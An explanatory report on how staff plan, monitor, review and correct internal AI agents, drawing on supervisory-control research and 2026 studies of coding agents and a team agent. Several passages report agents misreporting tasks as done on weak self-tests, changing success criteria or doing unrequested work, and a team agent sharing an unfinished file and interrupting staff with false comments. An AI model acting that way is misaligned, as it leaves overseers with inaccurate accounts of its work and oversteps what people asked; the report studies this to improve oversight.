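# How Staff Teach and Supervise AI Agents at Work

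## What internal AI agents are and what supervising them involves

An internal AI agent is an AI system that an organisation runs for its own staff and that can take actions in the organisation's systems as well as answer questions. It might post an invoice, file a bug report or send an email. Around 2025, companies began giving these agents standing jobs in their teams, and staff took on the new work of supervising them. Supervision includes planning what the agent should do, watching it, checking its output, correcting it and recording lessons for next time. Whether this work is worth doing depends on whether what staff teach the agent lasts and whether supervising it costs less than the agent saves.

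### An agent in an accounts department

C3 AI, an American software company, runs an agent on its own supplier invoices. *How C3 AI’s Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls* (Levi, 2026) explains how it works. Levi manages products at the company, which sells the same software to others, and the article gives no accuracy rate, so it is better evidence of how an agent fits into a department than of how well one performs.

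The finance team receives thousands of invoices a month as PDFs, scans and email threads. An analyst used to open each one, find the matching purchase order (the record of what the company had agreed to buy), compare the lines and amounts, check that nobody had already paid it, and enter it in the accounting system. Now the analyst forwards the invoice to the agent's inbox with a line of context. The agent identifies the supplier, pulls the purchase order and the supplier's recent invoices, compares them, and posts a draft record. It replies with a link to the draft, usually within a few minutes. AI models do the matching and generate the structured invoice. Ordinary code fetches the records, attaches the PDF and archives the email, because those steps need no judgement and C3 AI didn't want a model to vary how they are done.

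When a match is ambiguous, the agent stops and passes the invoice to a person. As of July 2026, a person still looked at most invoices anyway. The company set the thresholds so that the agent would skip an invoice rather than risk entering it wrongly, because an analyst can process a skipped invoice by hand, while a wrong entry causes trouble with the auditors.

A person could use a chatbot for part of this, to check whether the figures in the PDF and the purchase order agree. But they would have to find both documents, paste them in, read the answer and post the invoice themselves, and a mistake in the answer would have no effect until somebody acted on it. An agent's mistake can go straight into the ledger, so many agents have permission prompts, which are requests for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes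 these prompts for steps such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event.

Some internal agents are team agents, which belong to a whole team, share its chats and documents, and may act without being asked. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes one inside a large technology company. It had its own account, so people could give it access to a folder as they would with a colleague, and it could file a bug report because team members had been discussing a fault in chat. C3 AI's invoice agent is less of a team agent. It serves a department and has an inbox, but in Levi's example it starts work when an analyst forwards something.

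The word "teammate" doesn't reliably indicate which kind of system someone means. Qadri and colleagues cite a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. It found that nearly half the literature on AI "teammates" concerned one person and one assistant, with the person starting every exchange. Results from such experiments may not apply to an agent that posts unprompted in a channel of twelve people.

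### Why teaching an agent means writing things down

The model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers that its developer sets during training. Using the model does not change these numbers, so it stores nothing from an exchange. Each time the agent takes a step, software assembles a block of text containing the instructions, the task, the invoice and whatever else seems relevant, and the model responds to that text.

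Suppose an analyst tells the invoice agent that one supplier always bills freight on a separate line, so the extra line is not an error. The correction can work as long as that message is in the text the model receives. It has no effect on a new task the following week unless a person or software saved it and includes it in the new task's text.

A company can save a lesson in an instruction file, in agent memory or in code. An instruction file is a document of rules and facts that the agent reads when it starts work. Software developers keep such files under names like AGENT.md, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 experienced developers. Agent memory consists of notes from earlier work that software looks up and shows to the agent later. Code can apply a lesson regardless of the model's output, for instance by holding back any invoice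 with a freight charge above a set amount.

This is a narrower sense of learning than usual. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents an agent that joins a company's channels in the chat service Slack and "learns over time". It does so by accumulating stored information about the work. Administrators can confine that information to particular channels, so that an agent set up for sales passes nothing on to one set up for engineering. OpenAI likewise promises that its workspace agents "get better as teams use them", because they have memory and users can correct them in conversation. Both claims can be true even if the model never changes, provided that somebody saves the right note, the software finds it at the right moment and the model follows it. When the developer releases a newly trained model, the new model works from the existing notes.

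### Sheridan's account of supervisory control

People supervised capable machines for decades before AI agents existed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who oversee autopilots, power plants and industrial robots, and called their work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses the button that stops the doors from closing.

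The term came from the management of people. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy thought a person working through a computer was in much the same position as the supervisor. The comparison between machines and staff, which sellers of AI agents now make freely, is at least forty years old.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The 1984 workshop report uses "instruct" for the second stage, while Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, uses "teach" and explains it as giving commands. In an accounts department, for example, the finance team might plan by deciding which suppliers' invoices the agent may handle and when it must stop. The team would teach by putting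 those decisions into instructions and thresholds. An analyst would monitor by reading the agent's replies and opening the records, and intervene by taking over an invoice that has gone wrong. At the end of the month, the team might learn that the agent keeps mishandling credit notes, and change its plan.

The stages form loops that run at different speeds. Staff make small adjustments almost continuously while monitoring. An intervention leads back to teaching after a longer delay, and learning informs the next round of planning at even longer intervals. The scheme is useful for thinking about staff time, because time saved in one stage can create work in another. For example, a hurried plan leaves more problems to catch during monitoring.

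AI agents differ from the machines Sheridan had in mind in two ways. First, those machines largely carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas an AI agent has much more freedom in how it reaches a goal, so the supervisor may have to judge its method as well as the result. Second, the person does the learning in Sheridan's cycle, but what a person learns doesn't help an AI agent until somebody writes it down. This is one reason why Park and colleagues, who redrew the cycle in seven stages for software developers, replaced Sheridan's learning stage with updating stored documents.

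Sheridan and Hennessy also saw that trust would determine how much time supervision takes. An operator who distrusts the system spends extra time checking its low-level functions, and past some point prefers to do the job by hand and is more efficient that way. Operators respond to how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. They can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

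### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Sheridan's scheme lists a supervisor's tasks, and Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked whether a person can do them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

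Taking over from an automatic process requires skills that fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching the process may be out of practice at running it, however experienced they are. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. They also need a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than average.

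Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, according to laboratory studies Bainbridge cites. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for checking those decisions. Bainbridge's last irony is that the automated systems that hardly ever need a person may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice in their ordinary work. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

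About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained, although the machines had become faster and more reliable.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to office work, because it concerned process plants and flight decks, where a fault may leave minutes or seconds to act. An invoice can usually wait a few days, so an analyst who has lost track of the work has time to catch up. Handling a steady flow of exceptions also gives the analyst some practice, as Bainbridge acknowledged frequent alarms do for operators. But the point about leftover tasks fits office agents closely. *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, quotes Cosgrave of the firm Nearform on an agent that matches thousands of invoices to orders and receipts, picks out only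 the mismatches and drafts the query to the supplier. The accountant then "clears exceptions instead of trawling line by line". Accountants who do that well today probably learned what a normal invoice looks like by checking invoices line by line. Bainbridge had the same worry about the plants of 1983, which relied on former manual operators whose skills the next generation could not have.

### From chat assistants to team agents

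The first AI assistants in offices were chatbots for one person at a time. Programming tools then moved beyond suggesting code. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could take a description of a task, run commands and change many files without further help. In November 2025, Microsoft opened one-to-one chats with its Copilot assistant to groups and introduced agents meant to give every team, project and meeting "an AI teammate" (Microsoft, 2025).

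The large AI companies released their own shared agents in 2026. OpenAI launched workspace agents in April as an evolution of its customised chatbots, called GPTs. Its accounting team uses one to prepare month-end journal entries and reconciliations. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June, which puts a single Claude in each Slack channel for everyone there to share. Anthropic reported at the launch that its internal version was creating 65% of the product team's code. That figure comes from the company selling the product, and it doesn't show how much checking the code needed.

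Microsoft followed in November, announcing Copilot Workspaces and Autopilot in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026). Workspaces lets several people use and edit the same long-running agent workflow, and Autopilot is a more proactive agent, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026). On December 4, Microsoft's *What's New in Microsoft Teams* (2026) described agents in chats, channels and meetings as "digital teammates".

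*What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for keeping track of them, since its launch in May. The figure doesn't show how many of these agents do regular work. According to the same announcement, the questions customers now face include who owns each agent and whether it is worth its cost. TechSpot mentions recent stories of companies that have not seen the return they expected.

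In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue that most companies still teach employees how to write a good request, when the job is now to direct and oversee something that acts. In their research, people approached agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts, and their expectations about how closely to check the work differed accordingly. Ferrazzi and Smith suggest changing the role to suit the task, so that the same agent might be treated as an expert on a large dataset and as an intern in an unfamiliar situation. There are four main views on what companies should do: manage the agent like a new hire, treat it as a tool with a human owner, pass routine checks to software, or write new rules for a new kind of team member.

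## How staff instruct, watch and correct an agent during a task

Park and colleagues studied 19 developers to adapt Sheridan's five stages (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn) to AI agents. Each developer brought a task from their own projects, such as fixing faults in a trading system or building a website that analyses chess mistakes. They worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers derived a set of stages from the first eight sessions and checked it against the other eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop.

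Before the developers drew anything, the researchers showed them Sheridan's scheme. They told the developers not to feel bound by it, but it may still explain some of the resemblance between his stages and the new ones. The differences are more convincing, because participants arrived at them despite having seen his scheme. A 40-minute session is also too short to show how someone supervises the same agent over several weeks, so participants had to describe that from memory. All of them were doing software work, where a person can often test whether the result is right. Park and colleagues think the stages may apply to other office work, but point out that goals there can be vaguer and that such tests aren't always possible.

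They ended up with seven stages:

| Stage | What the person does | What comes next | Place in Sheridan's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the signs of success | Revise the plan, or start the agent | Plan, plus the first round of teach |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | Keep watching, leave it running, or stop it and plan again; review when it finishes | Monitor |
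| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Go back to watching, or review when it finishes | No stage of its own |
| Review | Judges the finished work | Check again in another way, teach, fix by hand, or accept | Part of monitor |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to change | The agent resumes, then review | Teach, for corrections only |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work directly | Review | Part of intervene |
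| Update assets (optional) | Saves a lesson in a file or other lasting material | The next plan | Learn |

### The first week of a sales report

To see how the stages fit together, suppose a sales analyst has an agent write the report that regional managers read every Monday.

The analyst starts by planning, asking the agent to total last week's orders by region, compare each total with the week before, explain any change of more than 5%, and save a draft without sending it. Sheridan treated planning and teaching as separate jobs, but an AI agent can act on ordinary language, so the plan is also the first lesson. "The planning itself was the teaching," one developer told Park and colleagues. Developers often revise a plan several times before the agent starts work, sometimes asking it to point out what is missing.

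The analyst watches until the agent opens the right sales database, then goes to a meeting. Sheridan and Hennessy had already noted that one supervisor might look after many automatic systems at once, but they did not treat the time when nobody is watching as a separate stage. Park's participants insisted that it was one. While an agent ran, one of them planned the next task and another watched YouTube. How much freedom people give an agent seems to depend more on the person than on the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they allowed varied much more between developers than between kinds of development work.

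When the analyst comes back, the draft puts sales in the North at £412,000, up 14% from £361,000. That looks too good for a quiet week. They open the orders and find that the agent ignored £41,000 of refunds. The true figure is £371,000, a rise of less than 3%.

Sheridan's scheme treats this kind of judgement as part of monitoring. Sheridan listed discovering when the machine "fails or completes its task" as a separate function, but it is much easier to see that an agent has finished a report than to see that the report is wrong. One of Park's participants explained why review needs its own stage. A plan can't capture everything a person wants, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the guesses only become visible in the result. For example, the analyst never mentioned refunds because everyone in the sales team knows about them.

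The analyst now teaches the agent, telling it to subtract refunds in the week the company issued them and to redo every region. The agent runs again, and the analyst reviews the new draft. The figures are right, but the paragraph underneath still describes a surge in the North. Rewriting the sentence takes less time than explaining the problem, so the analyst does it by hand, then reads the page once more. In Sheridan's account, a supervisor who intervened might reprogram the machine or take manual control. Park and colleagues treat these as separate stages because a new instruction sends the agent back to work, while a manual fix goes straight to another review.

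Finally, the analyst adds a line to the agent's instruction file saying that sales means orders minus refunds issued that week. This step takes the place of Sheridan's learning stage, and developers don't do it after every task.

### The second week

The following Monday, the plan is one sentence long because the earlier request and the note about refunds are both on file. The agent subtracts the refunds, and the analyst checks one region against the finance department's figure instead of going through the orders again.

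The agent's draft shows sales in the North falling by 22%, from £371,000 in the earlier week to £290,000 in the later one. The company moved its Scottish accounts into a new region on Wednesday, and the agent compared the smaller North with the old, larger one. The analyst tells it to recalculate the earlier week using the new boundaries. That gives £284,000, so sales in the North rose by about 2%. The agent corrects the table but doesn't update the paragraph below it, which still explains a steep fall.

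The analyst had fixed the same fault by hand a week before but wrote nothing down, so the agent had no record of the fix. Now the analyst adds a second line telling the agent to rewrite the commentary whenever the figures change.

The first week's note about refunds saved the analyst one correction and some checking. The manual fix was quicker than writing a note, but it saved no work in the second week. Neither the note nor the manual fix could have prevented the mistake about Scotland, because the business had changed. The analyst would have missed that mistake if they had stopped reviewing once the refunds were right.

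### Control before the task and shortcuts after it

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, a year before Park's study. At the time, most participants gave agents only small tasks, lasting perhaps a minute, in commercial software.

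Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight. "A priori control" means setting limits before handing over a task, such as listing files the agent must never delete. "Co-planning" means working out the approach with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces. The other two, "real-time monitoring" and "post hoc review", closely match Park's monitor and review stages. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, so the order of the four forms partly reflects their questions.

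Park's scheme places a priori control partly under planning and partly under updating assets, rather than in its own stage. It deserves separate treatment because someone other than the agent's user may be responsible for it. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model too. In the sales example, the IT department might let the agent read the sales database but not change it or send email. Those limits would hold even if the analyst wrote a careless plan.

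Developers in the interviews rarely watched agents work, because the tasks were short enough that they could wait and check the result. Stepping in halfway was also unreliable. One developer said an agent that had gone off course had to be stopped and restarted with a better request. This may be the most dated part of the study. By the summer of 2026, a developer in one of the online discussions that Park and colleagues studied described leaving agents to run for days. An early mistake in such a run can waste far more work than one in a short task.

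The interviewees discussed review more than any other form of oversight. They found it hard to read code they hadn't written, and there was a lot of it. Each correction meant reading everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. So they took shortcuts. They assumed an agent had followed a plan they liked, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations by people who can't check everything.

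Later evidence makes some of them look risky. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Each new request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agents reported a request as done when their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Tests can still be useful. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees relied on them heavily, but thought people had to review them and take full responsibility for them.

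Undetected mistakes also affect later work. A new request failed about twice as often when the code it depended on was already broken. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise checking a piece of work before asking for anything that builds on it. The sales analyst should settle the refunds before asking for a quarterly forecast based on the same totals.

Specific feedback also helps. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as telling the agent three times that its work was wrong. "You left out the refunds" is likely to work better than "the North looks wrong". But a vague complaint is still worth making, because false alarms do little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, the share of chains completed fell by at most two percentage points.

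### What makes supervision demanding

To see whether their stages fitted a wider group, Park and colleagues collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums on Reddit, written between May and August 2026. They used an AI model to find passages about supervision, and kept the 102 relevant threads with the most such passages. These threads contained 12,912 comments. The researchers then chose 30 of the threads at random and marked 1,114 passages by hand: 366 about review, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning, 127 about teaching, 74 about waiting, 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes.

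The counts show what people talk about, which may differ from how they spend their time. A developer who leaves an agent alone for three hours has little to write about, while one who has built elaborate instructions may want to show them off. The researchers also chose threads for how much discussion of supervision they contained. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked engineers how AI had changed the time they spent on different tasks. Reviewing code was the only task on which they tended to report spending more time, and the increase was modest. Reviewing also stands out in the Reddit threads, but the engineers' answers suggest a much smaller burden than 366 passages might imply.

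Of the three demands that came up at several stages, the most basic was keeping the agent to what the person wanted. Developers complained that agents changed the criteria for success, made unintended assumptions or added work that nobody had requested. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues similarly stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Correcting the agent doesn't always solve the problem. One developer on Reddit described long sessions in which the agent began to build on its own earlier assumptions, so each fix took it further from the plan.

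An agent can also do what the person asked and still produce work that isn't good enough. Developers described code that ran correctly but was repetitive or needlessly complicated, which makes it harder for the next person to change. The sales agent might produce six pages of accurate figures for managers who read only one page.

The last demand on staff was to understand work done by another person or an agent. Some developers read the agent's code as it appeared. One periodically wrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head", much like the hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his coworkers made decisions in meetings that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. The sales analyst will need the same kind of understanding when a manager asks why the North's figures look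 different this week.

### Planning more and saving guidance

Developers on Reddit responded to these demands by putting more effort into planning, turning repeated guidance into reusable material, and sharing supervision with other agents.

A thorough plan covers what the agent should do and what it should leave alone. Some developers listed the files it could change. Others wrote a one-line definition of "done" before the agent started, or had the agent interview them until it ran out of questions. Many split the work into smaller pieces than they would have if they were doing it themselves. For the sales report, the analyst might define the job as done when the regional totals add up to finance's total for the company and the report fits on one page, conditions that each take a few seconds to check.

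Some of these developers said that better plans meant less correction afterwards. Park and colleagues didn't measure this, and suggest that future studies test it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining the job would take more effort than the agent saved.

Developers can save a correction in a form that applies to later tasks, so that they don't have to repeat it. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent made and instructed the agent to add to it. Another held a review at the end of each stage of a project and used it to rewrite the agent's instructions. A third got tired of making the same comment and wrote a program to check for the problem automatically. Some used hooks, which are more dependable than written rules because they are ordinary code that runs at a set point whatever the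 agent decides. Developers also made notes for themselves. One had the agent record what the developer was doing and what came next, so that they could resume work after a break.

### Using one agent to review another

Developers handed some of their supervision to other agents, most often review. Typically, one agent wrote the code, another checked it for faults, and the two repeated this until the reviewer found nothing more. Some developers used models from different companies, hoping each would catch faults the others missed. Others had each reviewer check one thing, such as security or missing tests, because reviewers with broader instructions tended to give generic advice. A person often read the result after the agents had dealt with the obvious mistakes.

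In open-source software, agents are often the only reviewers who leave a record. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects. A pull request is a proposed change that someone must accept before it becomes part of the software. Among the pull requests with any recorded review, 59% had comments only from agents. People may have read some of these changes without commenting.

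Agents did poorly when Cuadron and Gupta tested them as reviewers. Ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct and half wrong, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The more lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty code, while the stricter ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. A reliable outside check was much more useful. When agents received one message after each failed request saying that the work was wrong, and had one chance to repair it, the share of chains of requests they completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. That message came from hidden tests in the experiment, but in an office it would usually have to come from a person or from a check against a trusted number, such as finance's total.

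In the experiment, reviewers gave one verdict on a whole piece of code. A reviewer could be bad at that and still notice individual faults worth fixing, but somebody has to sort the useful comments from the rest. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. A person who reads an agent's review will probably discard most of its suggestions. People wrote almost all the code that the agents reviewed, so the figures are weak evidence of how well agents review each other's work.

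People are more enthusiastic about mixing models than the evidence justifies. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The test was small, and Song, the paper's only author, had to discard one set of results because he couldn't confirm where the records came from.

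Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges from seven families of models. Because the judges shared errors, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Such a match is some evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence than if the agents' errors were unrelated.

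A person and an agent may make a better pair of reviewers. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of statistical data-analysis projects, which are closer to a sales report than most software is, and found that the two identified largely different problems. AI reviewers were good at catching technical errors that people often overlooked, but were worse at judging what the results meant, whether the account was coherent and whether it made sense to someone who knew the subject. On that evidence, the sales analyst could ask a second agent to recalculate the totals and look for missing refunds. They should still read the report themselves, because both agents may be unaware that the Scottish accounts have moved.

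## What happened when one company put an agent into more than 20 teams

The sales analyst supervised one agent, which worked when asked. The team agent that Qadri and colleagues studied took instructions from several people and often started work that nobody had requested. A large technology company put it into more than 20 of its teams, and over five months its conversations with staff came to more than 41,000 turns.

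### The agent and the people who described it

Teams added the agent, called Team Agent in the study, to their group chats and gave it access to shared folders. It could reply in a chat, react with an emoji, message someone privately, comment on documents, create new ones, and tag people in bug reports. It did much of this unprompted, because its designers wanted it to take as much initiative as possible. They also gave it a chatbot's usual friendly manner and a coaching function meant to encourage healthy communication.

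Teams could change parts of the agent's setup. Private messages were off unless a team administrator set up an "allow" list. One team gave the agent a name and a personality. Some teams put a single copy of the agent, with one shared memory, into several chats at once.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the rest were program managers (who coordinate projects), research scientists and a product manager. Four had used the agent for five months, but four had used it for only a week and could give little more than first impressions.

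Some of the paper's authors helped build the agent, but the three who conducted and analysed the interviews did not. They told participants that the developers would never see the raw interviews with names attached. This seems to have worked, since participants criticised the agent freely, but it could not prevent the authors from interpreting the results generously. The paper tends to explain failures as a clash between a capable agent and the unwritten customs of a workplace, although some of them, such as citing an out-of-date file, look like ordinary product faults.

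The study is good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often. The researchers deliberately chose people with positive and negative views, and asked each for one occasion when the agent had helped and one when it had done harm. They did not measure how long anyone spent correcting the agent. The company was also unusually keen on new technology, so staff elsewhere might have less patience. But most of the incidents took place in chats and shared documents, which any office has, so the findings probably apply more widely than those about reviewing code.

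### What staff had to correct

Many of the corrections concerned documents. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and cited old or speculative notes as if they were settled. It also reported differences between versions of a document as contradictions, when the team had changed its mind. One morning, developers arrived to find notifications of comments that marked passages as wrong or out of date. They had to stop work to go through the comments, which were false alarms. When colleagues brainstormed in chat, the agent sometimes turned the conversation into a document that nobody wanted or opened.

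The developers in Park's study could usually choose when to review an agent's work, but at this company the agent's comments interrupted people who had not asked it for anything. Its mistakes were also awkward to undo, because document software is designed for edits made by people who can explain or reverse them. When the agent made a series of edits to a shared document, staff had no easy way to identify them and roll them back.

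The agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 separate bug reports, as if vice-presidents fixed bugs. A team could probably prevent that with one line in an instruction file. A rule would be harder to write for another case, in which a participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in chat how it was going, the participant replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone, and the agent posted a link to it. The team already had permission to open the folder, so the agent broke no access rule, but it did not account for the fact that "I can't wait to show you" can mean "not yet". One participant pointed out that even the engineers could not always tell which information was for the team and which was for a wider audience.

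The agent's developers did write one firm privacy rule, which separated its one-to-one conversations from what it knew in the group chat so that it could not repeat private remarks there. But the rule also prevented something some participants wanted, which was for the agent to let what they told it privately guide what it did in the group without revealing it, as a good program manager would.

Other corrections took little time but were socially awkward. Team Agent sometimes offered to mediate a lively, friendly debate between colleagues and suggested that they hold a meeting. "We're doing fine discussing right here," one participant recalled thinking. Another noticed that the offer obliged someone to turn down a meeting with a colleague, even though neither of them had wanted to meet.

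### What the agent did well

A technical lead once asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent found one that a participant had posted a month earlier, since buried under other messages, and the team approved it. Another time, the agent found a bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried.

The agent also helped manage busy chats. In a channel with 1,500 members, it asked two people who were doing most of the talking to move to a side thread, and a participant thought it handled this well. It suggested that another group turn a long exchange into a meeting, and this time the suggestion was welcome. The agent could detect that an exchange was long, but not whether the people in it were stuck or enjoying themselves.

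The examples only partly support Qadri and colleagues' claim that the agent's initiative led to both its greatest successes and its most damaging failures. The agent found the design document because somebody asked for it, so an agent that only answered requests could have done the same. The bug is a better argument for initiative. A team that restricted the agent to answering requests would have avoided the false comments and the offers of mediation, but might never have learned about the bug.

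The enthusiasts and the critics were often the same people. The participant who called the agent a "lifesaver" also told the story of the developers' lost morning. The one who described the unusual bug also complained that the agent "polluted" documents. The agent kept tagging the vice-president of the team that had given it a name.

### Many supervisors for one agent

A member of the same team compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". Nobody had settled who was in charge of Team Agent or whose feedback it should follow, whereas with an ordinary tool, the person using it decides.

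Companies that sell such agents present shared control as an advantage. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that when Claude Tag works in a channel, "everyone can jump in, engage, and steer it in the right direction". Shared control can help because whoever first notices a mistake can correct it, but it depends on the nine people agreeing on the right direction.

One way to settle disagreements is by rank. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which each user has a level of authority, and the agent must follow the more senior person when two instructions conflict. That could work when a director and an analyst want different formats for the same report, but it doesn't help when the nine people are equals or when the junior person is responsible for the task.

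Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that some decisions shouldn't depend on rank. Suppose Alice asks the team's agent to book a room once the agenda is final, and the agent agrees. Later a colleague writes, "Don't book it." On their account, only Alice, someone she has named, or someone authorised by company policy can cancel the request, so being her manager isn't enough.

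The researchers tested six models in scripted office chats, varying who cancelled the request and how. When a colleague of equal rank cancelled the task directly and there was no stated policy, two of the more capable models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs. Some of this was simply failure to do the task, since they also dropped 31% and 17% of tasks that nobody had cancelled. Most models also did badly in the reverse case, where Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead. Five of the six obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

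Adding a paragraph of policy made these two models much less likely to drop a task without checking when the speaker had no right to cancel it. The policy stated that only the requester or someone they named could cancel, and that the agent should check any other cancellation with the requester. The share of runs in which the model wrongly dropped the task fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol. These figures include responses to hints and automated notices as well as direct cancellations.

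Even with the policy, smaller models often acknowledged Alice's own cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Having the agent keep a running list of its promises, and which ones still stood, ended this in four of the five models tested with it. The tests were short scripts with one right answer, whereas real colleagues are vaguer about what they want and who is responsible. Still, a team that shares an agent could write a similar one-paragraph policy in a few minutes.

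The nine supervisors also needed to know what the others had already taught the agent. The participant who made the comparison with an intern described telling the agent to stop responding so much. It answered "Sure", but the participant had no idea whether or where it had recorded the change. It might have saved a note for that chat, for every chat it was in, or not at all. The participant's colleagues knew even less. If the agent later didn't answer one of them, that person would have no way of knowing that the cause was a request made weeks before.

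Claude Tag deals with this more openly, at least as Anthropic's user guide describes it. Anyone in a channel can ask the agent to list what it has saved there, and can tell it to change or forget an entry. Administrators can also see a log of its actions and who requested each task. A team can therefore find and remove a bad lesson, but a colleague can just as easily remove a good one they dislike. A team can give a rule more weight by making it a standing instruction, which Anthropic ranks above channel memory, but members can edit their channel's standing instructions too.

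Sharing an agent can also leave nobody responsible. One participant described asking for help in a group chat and seeing the agent respond first. The agent did not help, but colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing. The agent's emoji reactions could have a similar effect, since people in these chats used an emoji to signal that they had seen a message or taken care of it. Checking the agent's work for errors would not reveal this kind of failure, because the harm comes from colleagues no longer offering help.

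### Staff who felt watched

Several participants felt the agent was watching them. One said, "It feels like big brother." The coaching function made this worse by sending people private messages about their tone. One participant began to feel a "need to be super positive all the time" in case the agent complained.

Some people responded by talking elsewhere. A group of team leads moved sensitive conversations about hiring to where the agent couldn't see them, and other staff set up private chats without it. One participant had worked to make the team's chat a place where people could be candid, and felt that the agent had undermined this. Another suspected that their team was using its chat less, but nobody checked this against the message records.

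Where one copy of the agent served several chats, staff worried that it would leak information from a channel of 20 people to a channel of 1,500. Limits on memory can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Tag can save notes from any public channel and then read them everywhere in the workspace. A public channel may have only 20 regular readers, who may not expect their conventions or decisions to turn up in other channels.

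What the agent collected doesn't easily explain the rest of the discomfort. Qadri and colleagues report that Team Agent's data gathering was not functionally different from that of the company's email and chat systems, which already stored the same messages. Unlike those systems, Team Agent joined in the conversation and commented on how people behaved.

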